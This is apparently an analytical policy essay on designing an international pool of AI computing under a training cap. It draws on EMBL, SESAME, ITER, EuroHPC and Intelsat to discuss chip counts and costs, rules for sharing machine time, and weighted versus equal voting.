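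EMBL has its headquarters in Heidelberg, and its members can vote to open facilities elsewhere. The original plan included outposts at DESY in Hamburg and the Laue-Langevin institute in Grenoble, according to Europhysics News (1973). Both were physics centres with large machines that biologists could use, so EMBL did not have to build its own. The start-up costs, including the outposts, were roughly $11 million at 1972 prices. Germany provided the main site and donated 12 million marks. EMBL now has six sites, according to Wikipedia's *European Molecular Biology Laboratory*.

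Of EMBL's sites, the European Bioinformatics Institute in Hinxton, England, is the most like a compute service. It maintains large public databases of genes, proteins and other biological data, along with tools for searching them. A researcher in Nairobi can use them over the internet without submitting a proposal, and Kenya does not have to be a member of EMBL.

This works because serving one more user of a database costs very little. A pool could publish datasets and open-weight models in the same way. Chip time has to be divided, however, so the pool would need a rule for deciding who goes first once demand exceeds capacity.

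### SESAME: poorer members, some of them enemies

SESAME is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped machine that makes fast-moving electrons give off very bright light, including X-rays. Scientists use the light to study materials, proteins and ancient objects. SESAME's members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Türkiye, though Pakistan has indicated it is inclined to leave.

SESAME's *Statutes of the International Centre for Synchrotron-Light for Experimental Science and Applications* provide for "free access to all scientists of SESAME members in relevant areas of research". They also open the laboratory to scientists from the rest of the world. SESAME may not do classified military work or any other secret research, and it must eventually publish its results.

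In practice, free access means the right to apply. *SESAME* (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025), written by staff of SESAME and CERN, reports that a committee of international experts reviews proposals and can usually give time to 50–60% of them. Recent rounds have attracted about 150 proposals every six months. The only firm reservation of machine time is for users from Türkiye, a SESAME member, who get part of the time on an experimental station that a Turkish consortium paid for. A task force is considering a similar station for African scientists. That would be closer to what a pool would need, but someone would have to pay for it.

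SESAME has had money problems throughout. In 2012, Iran, Israel, Jordan and Türkiye each promised $5 million towards construction, but Iran has not been able to pay. At Colossus's cost per chip, the other three pledges together would buy about 450 H100s. The EU and Italy added several million euros, Jordan gave the land and a building, and European laboratories donated much of the equipment. The members could not have built SESAME without outside help, and a compute pool for states with few chips would need it too.

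SESAME's planners originally meant to rebuild a second-hand machine from Berlin, but in 2004 they decided to build a new main ring and use the old parts to feed electrons into it. Lausi and colleagues credit this decision with making the laboratory internationally competitive. It opened in 2017, twenty years after the offer from Berlin, and the first users arrived in 2018. A compute pool offered donated chips would face a similar choice. The chips could be useful for teaching or small models, but a pool that relied on them would always be behind.

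SESAME also trains people who have never used a synchrotron. A workshop in November 2026, the *IAEA Annual Training Workshop on Synchrotron Techniques and Applications at SESAME*, covered how to run experiments and write a competitive proposal. Without such training, a new member might win very little beam time for years.

SESAME has kept going through severe conflict among its members. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026 (Mukhatzhanova, 2026, *War in the Middle East*), yet the laboratory invited proposals in 2026 for experiments in the first half of 2027. It may help that SESAME's X-rays offer no decisive military advantage. Its survival is encouraging for a pool that included rivals, but it is not evidence that the laboratory makes them less hostile. Lausi and colleagues describe its aim of bringing the region together as still "elusive".

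### Do these models suit AI chips?

**Chips lose value quickly.** ITER's founders signed their agreement in 2006, and the project expects research to begin in 2034. If chips last about four years, a compute pool would go through seven generations of hardware in that time. Paying for one large construction project, as ITER does, would therefore fail for the pool.

CERN's annual contributions would work much better, because a pool needs a steady budget to replace its chips. Replacing the proposed European laboratory's €13 billion worth of chips every four years at the same price would cost about €3.3 billion a year, before electricity or salaries. CERN's charge for late joiners would have to change, since billing a new member for chips that the pool was about to scrap would be unfair.

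Contributions in kind might work better for chips than they have for fusion. Chips are standard products, so a bad batch from one member would not stop the rest from working. Timing would matter more, though, because chips delivered three years late would be near the end of their useful life. The pool should therefore credit chips at their value on delivery. It could also follow EMBL in using other organisations' sites, starting with existing data centres to save years of construction.

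A stock cap would relieve some of this pressure. If nobody could add to the world's total capacity, an older chip would stay useful until it broke down or used too much electricity.

**A compute pool's results are worth money.** CERN must publish its results, which suits discoveries that no company could sell. The same rule would discourage businesses from training models on a pool's machines, and it would be wrong for a hospital using patient records. SESAME's ban on all secret research would cause the same problems.

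ITER's licences are a better starting point. Under similar rules, the pool would own a model its staff trained, and every member could use it for public research without paying. Members could also license it for their companies on equal terms. Members' rights are weaker for anything a company created before it joined the project. If that material includes trade secrets, ITER's annex generally requires only "best efforts" to license it to other members or supply a product that contains it. If a pool adapted an existing commercial model, as the Frontier AI Collaborative might, its members could therefore have no firm right to the most valuable part. The pool would have to negotiate that right before it started work.

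ITER's rules also assume that the organisation and its members work on one project. A ministry that rented time on a pooled compute facility to train its own model would expect to own the result, as it would with a commercial cloud provider.

**Private companies are ahead in AI.** No company was trying to rival CERN's accelerators, but an AI pool would start well behind the companies, so CERN's ambition to own the best machine in the field is a poor model. In fusion, where the public project has been slow, start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), although no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility uses. ITER now passes knowledge to private fusion projects, according to ITER (2026), which is useful but different from leading the field.

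EMBL is instructed to do what national institutions cannot easily do. A similar instruction would suit a compute pool, which could concentrate on work that companies neglect, such as models for languages with few paying customers. The pool could realistically catch up with the companies only under a training cap.

**Some of the work may have to stay secret.** CERN can ban military work fairly easily because its experiments have few direct military uses and its results are public. But a model that summarises medical reports can also summarise intercepted messages. A pool could keep CERN's ban, though it could not rely on publication to enforce it and would need to check what users were doing.

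Publication could itself be dangerous, for example if a model were good at finding weaknesses in software. ITER's rules offer some help, because members may use what they receive from the project only for peaceful purposes and can delay publication long enough to protect an invention. ITER must also keep secret any confidential information a company shares with it, and pay compensation if misuse causes damage. These protections are adequate for the design of a magnet, but compensation would be of little use if someone stole a dangerous model, because the owner could not get every copy back.

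CERN's and EMBL's openness would still suit safety research, public datasets and models that are safe to release. Confidential work would need separate machines or strong barriers between users. None of the four laboratories has had to protect anything its own members' intelligence agencies would badly want to steal.

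## How large would the facility have to be, and how would time on it be shared?

A pool's size depends mainly on the level of the cap. If members may only train small models, about a thousand chips can complete the largest permitted run in a month. Running the finished models for hundreds of millions of people takes far more chips, and restricting training does little to reduce that demand.

### The cost of the largest permitted run

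An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. Dividing the FLOP in a run by the FLOP one chip performs in an hour gives the number of chip-hours:

10²⁴ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

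That is about 975 chips running for 30 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a hundred times as many.

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The costs below use both prices.

| Training cap | Chip-hours | Chips for a 30-day run | Rent |
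|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7,000 | 10 | $19,000–25,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 700,000 | 975 | $1.9–2.5 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | 9,750 | $19–25 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | 97,500 | $190–250 million |

These figures cover one successful run and leave out staff, data and earlier experiments, so the full cost of a model could be several times higher. But training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve the chip-hours.

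A cap could well be as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above that level and monitoring those above 10²² FLOP. (This is David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Adrien Abecassis of the bridge-power memo.) They chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better algorithms and data will make future models more capable with the same compute.

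Two open-weight models already exceed the proposed limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would let people keep using current AI, so a pool could presumably run these models even though nobody could lawfully train a new one at that scale. For general use, they might be better than anything the pool could train. The pool's own training would be more useful for work they do badly, such as translating languages with little text online.

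Scher and colleagues would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and five years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone training near the cap would therefore have to use a monitored site. But a state could build its own fairly cheaply, since 975 H100s would cost about $30 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

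The case for pooling is weaker if the only limit is a low training cap, because many middle-income states could pay for the largest legal run on their own. A pool would matter more to states that could not.

Even with many members, a pool would not need a very large machine for training under the low cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. About 8,000 chips, if always busy, would let a hundred members each train one model at the cap every year. Renting the chips would cost $190–250 million a year in total. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, one model per member each year would require 800,000 chips and $19–25 billion a year, so the members would have to share a few models instead.

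### Renting or buying

GPU rents change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, when on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. By 7 September, the hourly rent was $3.28, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). A pool that relied on renting could go over budget or be unable to get chips.

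At $2.74 an hour, renting an H100 continuously for about 16 months costs as much as buying one, before electricity and buildings. A pool with steady work should therefore probably buy its chips, and could sometimes choose older ones. The newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour to rent on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At October's H100 price, a B200 would have to do about three and a half times as much work as an H100 to be better value, though H100 rents were rising too.

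### How many chips would users need?

Inference is harder to estimate because it depends on what people do with the models. The following example uses an imaginary group of states with 500 million people, and all of its values are assumptions. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, and parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

| Assumption | Value |
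|---|---|
| Daily users | 100 million, a fifth of the population |
| Tokens per user per day | 10,000 |
| Parameters the model uses for each token | 30 billion |
| Operations per token | 60 billion, or two for each parameter |
| Share of the chip's theoretical speed | 10%, because inference often waits for memory |

A developer could train a model of this size on about 5.6 trillion tokens without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP. The users would need 6 × 10²² FLOP a day, which takes about 7,000 H100s on average. Demand would vary over the day, and if it peaked at three times the average, the pool would need 21,000 chips to avoid delays.

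At this rate, the service would perform as many operations in 17 days as the developer used to train the model. Over a year, it would use nearly 90 times as many chip-hours as the training run. Renting 21,000 chips for a year would cost about $500 million, which is only $5 per daily user but more than 200 times the rent for the training run.

The result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens than people asking questions. If 1 million of the users ran agents that each used 5 million tokens a day, the pool would need another 35,000 chips on average, five times as many as all the ordinary users need.

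Inference would probably still take more chip-hours than training under a higher cap. If a developer used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as many tokens, training would take a hundred times as many chip-hours and inference ten times as many. The same 100 million users would then need 210,000 chips at the busiest time, and a year of inference would take about nine times as many chip-hours as the training run.

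A pool with enough chips to serve this population at the busiest time would also have plenty of time left for its members' training, because two thirds of its chips would be idle on average. Under the low cap, the 14,000 idle chips could in principle complete about 175 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year, though the real number would be lower because training would have to stop whenever users returned.

### Comparison with existing and planned clusters

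Frontier companies are building much larger clusters. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. The 2025 figure already looks low, since Colossus's chips and other hardware cost roughly $7 billion. At Colossus's cost per chip, the 21,000 chips in the example would cost about $700 million.

Europe's public machines are closer to the size a pool might need. The EU has 19 "AI Factories", which are supercomputers with support services for companies and researchers, according to Quartz (2026). The most powerful, Jupiter, has roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents and could just about serve the imaginary population.

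As a next step, the EU now wants up to seven gigafactories instead of five. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets minimum sizes for two types. Up to four medium-scale sites would start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000, while up to three large ones would start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. Each would cost at least €4–5 billion. The tender includes a benchmark for converting counts of other chips into H100-equivalents.

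The table shows how long each machine would take to reach two possible caps if every chip worked on the same run at 40% of an H100's speed.

| Machine | Capacity in H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 24,000 | 29 hours | 4 months |
| Medium-scale gigafactory, when complete | 75,000 | 9 hours | 39 days |
| Large gigafactory, when complete | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
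| Colossus in March 2025, counting each chip as one H100 | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days |

Under the low cap, a gigafactory would be far larger than training alone would require. Jupiter could perform the largest legal run about 300 times a year. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a large gigafactory could complete about 12 maximum-size runs a year. A pool of that size could give each of a dozen members one run a year, but it would have no capacity left for inference.

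No gigafactory exists yet. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target start date. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium-scale sites to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their budgets.

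The funding is also uncertain. The EU has committed €1 billion, but another €4 billion for the expansion depends on its next long-term budget, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven sites reached their minimum size, they would have a total of 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 3.5% of the world's present capacity. That share would be much smaller by the time they opened unless a cap had stopped growth elsewhere.

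### How EuroHPC divides time

EuroHPC has detailed rules for sharing machines between governments. Under a 2021 EU regulation, the Union pays up to half of the purchase and running costs of EuroHPC's high-end supercomputers, and the host country or a group of countries pays most of the rest. The Union receives a share of machine time that corresponds to its contribution, and it keeps that share if another country joins later. The organisation that runs the machine must have an audited procedure for recording who uses it, and must report to EuroHPC every year.

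Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the Union and each participating state will receive time on the gigafactories in proportion to what they pay. If the Union paid €200 million towards a site, one state €120 million and another €80 million, the Union would get half of the public time and the two states would get 30% and 20%.

Most of the machine would not be public, however. The Union may contribute up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must at least match its payment. Private companies cover the rest and sell the remaining time. In the current tender, governments contribute by agreeing in advance to buy time for a period such as five years.

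The public share could be much less than a third of the machine, because the price of an hour also has to cover electricity, staff and profit. The Union and the states might spend €1 billion in total on a medium-scale site. At an invented price of €3 per chip-hour, this would pay for about 7,600 chips running continuously for five years, or a tenth of the chips at the completed site.

The private companies need large customers for the rest of the capacity. Open Future warns that these customers will probably include the American cloud companies that Europe wants to depend on less. A pool with the same business model could end up guaranteeing its members only a small share of someone else's data centre.

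Public bodies, EU-funded research projects and small companies working on innovation can use the Union's own share of the time free of charge. EU-funded projects also have reserved capacity and priority in the schedule. If one type of user gets far too little time compared with demand, EuroHPC's board must correct the imbalance. The Union can also hold competitions and give free time to projects that build advanced open models.

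These rules are a useful precedent for a pool because they separate the decision about how much time each government gets from the decision about who may use it. But every participant in EuroHPC can afford to pay something. Eighteen member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the gigafactory tender opened, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, and none of them is poor by world standards. A pool that used the same formula would give almost no time to states without money.

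### Choosing a rule for dividing time

A hypothetical pool with 20,000 H100s and 20 members shows how much the rule for sharing time matters. One small, poor member pays 0.1% of the budget and has 2% of the members' total population.

| Rule | The small member's share | Time to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal national entitlements | 1,000 chips | 29 days | The member may not have enough engineers to use them |
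| Shares by contribution | 20 chips | 4 years | Rich members get nearly everything |
| Scientific merit | Anything from none to well over 1,000 chips | Depends on its proposals | Experienced applicants win most of the time |
| Need, measured by population | 400 chips | 73 days | Members will argue about how to measure need |
| Reserved equal blocks, with unused time returned | Up to 1,000 chips when it books them | 29 days | Members may run pointless jobs to avoid losing time |

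**Equal entitlements** are easy to understand and hard for a large member to take away. They fit a cap fairly well, because every state gives up the same right to exceed it. But a country with three machine learning engineers cannot do much with 1,000 chips. If half of the members used only a tenth of their allotted time, 9,000 of the pool's 20,000 chips would sit idle, which would be hard to defend under a stock cap.

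**Shares by contribution** give rich states a reason to pay and avoid arguments about whose research is best. Theory also supports them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. One of her principles is that the rules for using a shared resource should match the rules for contributing to it. An arrangement that lets members take without giving is unstable.

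Even a poor state contributes by complying with the cap, but a formula based only on payments would leave this out. The pool could instead give every complying member a minimum share of time and divide the rest according to payments.

**Scientific merit** is the usual basis for selection at research facilities such as CERN. The US National AI Research Resource, which Garrido-Merchán groups with EuroHPC as a public pool of computing, also selects on merit. Only one government backs it, so it has no national shares to divide. In its pilot, which began in 2024, researchers and teachers at American institutions submit proposals, and reviewers decide which ones should receive computing from government agencies and companies.

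Allocating time by competition has an advantage over equal entitlements because the time goes to people who have a plan for using it. But good proposals depend on earlier access. A team that has already trained models can estimate how many chips it needs, show preliminary results and cite its own papers. A first-time applicant in Lusaka may have an equally good idea but none of this evidence.

A separate competition for new applicants would help, as would small trial grants with a short application. A team could use 10,000 chip-hours, worth about $27,000 at October's rental prices, to test its code and gather results for a larger proposal. The pool could make 70 such grants with the chip-hours used by one 10²⁴ run.

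Members would have to define **need** before sharing time by it, though it sounds like the fairest basis. Defining it by population would favour very large countries such as India, which already has a public chip programme. Counting the chips a country lacks would reward governments for not investing. Disease or poverty rates might identify the people who could benefit most, but a country with a high rate of malaria may not have a malaria project that needs 400 chips. Need works better for inference, where the number of users is a fairly direct measure of demand and the pool can count them.

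### Blocks, queues and unused hours

A promise of chip-hours can be nearly worthless if a member gets too few chips at once or can't predict when they will be available. A member could receive 700,000 chip-hours as 975 chips for a month or as 80 chips for a year, but a project that takes one month under the first arrangement would take twelve under the second. If the hours came as spare capacity at unpredictable times, a large run might never finish.

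EuroHPC JU addresses this problem only partly. When governments ask for an undivided block of chips for exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training large models, gigafactory operators need only make their "best efforts" to provide one. The timing depends on mutual agreement, because other customers will also be using the machine. To guarantee access for training, a pool would have to commit to the number of chips, how long they would be available and the latest start date.

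Reserving time for each member and releasing whatever it does not book is probably the best way to reconcile such a guarantee with efficient use. Each member would have a block of time every quarter and a deadline for booking it. After the deadline, any unbooked time would go to a common queue, where researchers from all members could compete for it. The member would have its full block again the next quarter. A poor state could thus start slowly without losing its share, and the chips would be in use in the meantime.

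Members should not be able to save unused time indefinitely. If ten of the 20 members in the example saved their time for three quarters and claimed it all in the fourth, they would need 40,000 chips and the other ten would need their usual 10,000, but the machine has only 20,000.

Under a strict deadline, a ministry that expects to lose its time may book it for something useless. The pool could discourage this by rewarding states that return time early, for example with a higher place in the queue later in the year. EuroHPC's rules offer no such reward. States may give their time to the Union, mainly for start-ups and small companies, but it does not count towards their contributions, so they have little reason to give it other than generosity.

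Queues are a more serious problem for urgent work. On a busy machine, a job that needs 1,000 chips has to wait until enough smaller jobs finish, and chips that become free early may sit idle until then. A physics team might accept a month's delay, but a health ministry tracking an epidemic could not. Scientific reviews and security checks on applicants also take time.

Training can usually be paused for urgent jobs, because developers regularly save their progress during a run and would lose only the work since the last save. The pool could let urgent jobs displace training and give the affected members their time back later. It would need a narrow definition of "urgent" to keep members from claiming priority for routine jobs, and someone to apply it quickly. Inference for hospitals and other public services is less flexible, because doctors and other users need answers promptly. It should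 have its own chips, with training allowed on them only when they would otherwise be idle.

The 20,000 chips could be divided into 8,000 for inference, 8,000 for equal national blocks and 4,000 for scientific competition. Each member could then train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days. On the earlier assumptions, the inference chips could serve roughly 38 million daily users. Rich members with strong universities would want more chips for competition, while poor members would want larger blocks or more inference, so the final division would depend heavily on how the pool counted their votes.

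## Who would vote, and with what weight?

If every state in the pool of 20,000 chips had one vote, the poor members could probably impose their preferred division of the pool, whereas a handful of rich members could impose theirs if votes were weighted by payments. The voting rule also determines who can later change the other rules, including any promise of access.

### Four rules and their costs

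Under equal voting, each state has one vote, and a decision needs a simple majority or a larger share such as two-thirds. Contribution-weighted voting gives members votes in proportion to what they pay or supply. Unanimity lets any member block a decision. A double majority requires a majority of states and a majority of contributions.

The legal scholars Posner and Sykes, as reported in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), describe the basic trade-off in setting the required majority. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and harder because more states have to agree, but it makes membership safer because fewer states can be outvoted. Governments are therefore easier to persuade to join under unanimity than under a simple majority, even though unanimity makes it harder for the organisation to act.

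Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, also reports how common each voting rule is. Its figures come from the political scientists Blake and Payton, whose data cover roughly 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Small organisations and those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. Weighted voting is typical of development banks and commodity organisations, where capital or trade volumes provide an obvious basis for the weights.

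These shares are approximate, since many organisations use different rules for different subjects. The Forethought note lists CERN only under simple majority, for example, although CERN's Convention requires a two-thirds majority for budgets and new programmes. The note is also an informal review that took about 20 hours and drew heavily on conversations with language models.

Blake and Payton expect, on theoretical grounds, that members will comply less well with decisions made by weighted voting. This matters for a pool whose purpose is partly to keep states inside a cap. Unanimity should produce better compliance, but in a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations, also reported by Forethought, respondents thought that bodies deciding by consensus were worse at solving problems.

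### A pool with 40 members

Suppose a pool has 40 members. One pays 40% of the budget, another pays 20%, ten pay 3% each, and the other 28 share the last 10%, or about 0.36% each.

| Rule | A group that could pass a decision | Who could block one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | 21 of the smallest payers, with 7.5% of the budget | Any 20 states |
| Votes by contribution, simple majority | The two largest payers | The two largest payers, or the largest and four of the 3% payers |
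| Unanimity | All 40 states | Any state |
| Double majority, more than half of each | The two largest payers and any 19 others | The two largest payers together, or any 20 states |
| Double majority, two-thirds of each | The two largest payers and any 25 others | The largest payer alone, or any 14 states |

If votes were weighted by contribution, the two largest contributors could cut every other member's computing time on their own. If each state had one vote, 21 states could commit the whole budget while paying less than 8% of it. Requiring a two-thirds majority of states would hardly help the large contributors, because the 27 smallest could reach it while paying less than 10% of the budget.

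A double majority rules out both outcomes. If the threshold is more than half, the largest payer cannot pass or block a decision alone, but the two largest payers can block one together. Twenty of the smallest payers, who together contribute about 7% of the budget, can also block a decision.

Raising the threshold to two-thirds of contributions gives the largest payer, which contributes 40%, a veto even when the other 39 members agree, so requiring a higher majority is less inclusive here than it sounds.

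### What the founding texts require

CERN gives each member one vote, however much it pays. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of those voting, budgets need two-thirds of those voting, and new programmes need two-thirds of all members. States generally have no vote on the details of a programme they have not joined. A pool could likewise deny a vote on training runs to a state that paid only for inference.

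CERN also suspends the vote of a member that owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined. The other members can let it vote anyway, by a two-thirds majority, if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. A pool with poor members would need this exception, because a state could otherwise lose its say over its own access through sanctions or a currency crisis.

EMBL also gives its member states equal votes. The *Rules of Procedure for the Council of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2017) list the majority needed for 22 subjects. Contributions count towards the majority for only two of them, the annual budget and a decision on whether to end the laboratory or limit its life after the first seven years. Five subjects, including changes to the programme, require unanimity, and most of the rest need two-thirds of the states.

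The budget passes if two-thirds of the states voting agree and those states provide at least two-thirds of total contributions. To prevent any single state from having a veto, the budget also passes if every state but one votes for it. Large payers would still have strong protection. In the 40-member pool, the largest payer would need only one ally to block the budget, and that ally could be a state paying 0.36%.

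Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, members must agree unanimously on a dozen subjects, including the total budget, changes to how they share costs, new members and the choice of director-general. On other matters they try to reach consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions. According to Forethought, the weights match the members' shares of the construction cost, so Europe has 45.6% of the votes. The Agreement leaves the voting threshold to the council's rules of procedure, but if a simple majority of the weighted votes were enough, Europe and one partner could outvote the other five.

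ITER's host, Europe, must also consent to decisions on health, safety, licensing and the environment. This is reasonable for a nuclear site. In an AI facility, "safety" could cover what information a model contains and who may use it, so a pool that copied the clause should limit it to the building, its power supply and similar local matters.

EuroHPC is the closest precedent for a compute pool. Under the European Union's *Statutes of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, the Union holds half the votes and must cast them as a block. How the other half is divided depends on the subject of the vote.

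| Subject | How the states' half is counted | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access conditions for the Union's share of time, membership, the director and administrative spending | Equally | The Union and at least half of the states |
| Plans to buy supercomputers and the choice of hosts | By number of states and population | The Union and 55% of the EU states taking part, with 65% of those states' population |
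| Tenders for a particular machine, and its transfer or sale | By contribution to that machine | 75% of all votes |

The Union can block every decision in the table. The 75% majority in the last row requires the Union plus states with half of the contribution-weighted votes. Absent members' votes count towards the total, so a state that stays away makes the majority harder to reach. These are the 2021 rules. The Council of the EU (2025) reported changes to the states' voting rights for the gigafactories, as part of the amendment that became law in January 2026.

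The Union's block of votes works because the Union represents most of the participating states. No single contributor to a global pool could claim half the votes on that basis.

### Why the United States accepted limits in Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under temporary agreements. Each country's voting weight was based on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which favoured the United States because of its links to Hawaii and Guam.

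The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17% in total, and every founder's share shrank proportionally to make room for them. According to Forethought, this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. But 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, so one of these figures is probably slightly wrong.

The United States had a majority of the votes but could not make important decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so they required some European support. For decisions on the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions for 60 days, but not block them if the other four countries agreed. In practice, the members made most decisions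 unanimously.

The Americans could have built a satellite system without partners. They had a large technical lead, and they had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the agreements. Forethought gives several reasons why they chose to share control:

- They wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on developing countries would have spoiled it.
- Other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them.
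- The system needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by equal votes.
- The likely alternative was a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which would mainly have served rich countries.

They also wanted to move quickly. To get a fast agreement on favourable terms, they promised to negotiate a permanent one later, when everyone expected the American lead to be smaller. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They also created an assembly in which each state had one vote.

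A cap on compute could give the United States a similar reason to compromise, because it would need other governments to stop companies from building outside the cap. The United States also depends on suppliers such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, whereas it needed little foreign technology for satellites. But it accepted a smaller future share of Intelsat partly because it expected to become less dominant. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to do the same.

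Intelsat is a weaker precedent for states without chips. The Americans kept developing countries out of the first negotiations partly because they expected those countries to demand equal votes. The countries that won concessions in 1964 were mostly rich allies, and Europe negotiated as a bloc.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a modern version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). Companies would develop AGI under contract to an international organisation, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises the idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the details to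 be wrong.

Votes would follow equity, meaning ownership shares in the project.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other founders together: the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

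Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company gets the contract, what values and limits the AI should have, when to deploy a model or release its trained parameters, and whether to change the treaty. MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty leaves this out.

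The omission could let the United States make major decisions alone. If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other eight founders would together have 67%, just enough for a major decision. But companies and individuals would get no votes with their shares. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the American share of the vote would rise to 67.5%, enough for a major decision under the draft treaty. Either the requirement for founders' consent or a fixed ceiling on the American vote would prevent this.

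To be in good standing, a non-member state would have to avoid attacking members and get permission before training models above 10²⁷ FLOP. In return, it would receive part of the reserved equity, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. MacAskill's summary also includes cheap but restricted remote access to models, whereas the draft treaty provides only that the state could buy such access and does not mention the price.

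Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would receive about 0.08% of the equity. Even India, with roughly 18% of the world's population, would receive less than 1%. Countries need more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board, and the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so the reserved shares are mainly a claim on profits.

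A state outside the project could also lose its good standing, and with it access to the models and to AI-related trade, through a vote in which it had little or no part. To Kenya, such access looks much more like a discretionary grant than a guarantee. China could join only by buying some of the 23%, and it would find that offer hard to accept from an organisation controlled by its main rival.

The voting shares might last a long time. The treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreements were, but permanent terms would not be due until five years after AGI was developed or 2045, whichever came first. By then the project could have made its most important decisions.

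### What large payers and small states would accept

A state that pays 40% of the budget has good reason to want more than one vote in 40. If the pool buys the wrong chips, that state loses more than a hundred times as much as one of the smallest payers. It could also keep its money and build at home, at least up to its national quota. Large powers have mostly accepted equal votes where the stakes were low or they could easily leave. Forethought cites the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions don't bind states, and the trade agreement GATT, which was mainly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave.

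The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. The authority's council divides states into four groups, including the largest investors, the largest consumers of the minerals and developing countries. Important decisions need two-thirds of the council and a majority in each group. Forethought attributes the US absence to the lack of weighted voting, but that is probably only part of the explanation, since joining would also have meant accepting a much broader treaty on the law of the sea.

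Small states have an equally good argument. Under a cap, they would give up the right to build freely, and a promise of computing time would be worth little if two rich members could cancel it. Unequal votes are also hard to correct later. In the International Monetary Fund, voting power depends on members' quotas, and changing the quotas requires 85% of the votes. The United States holds more than 15%, so it can block a change alone.

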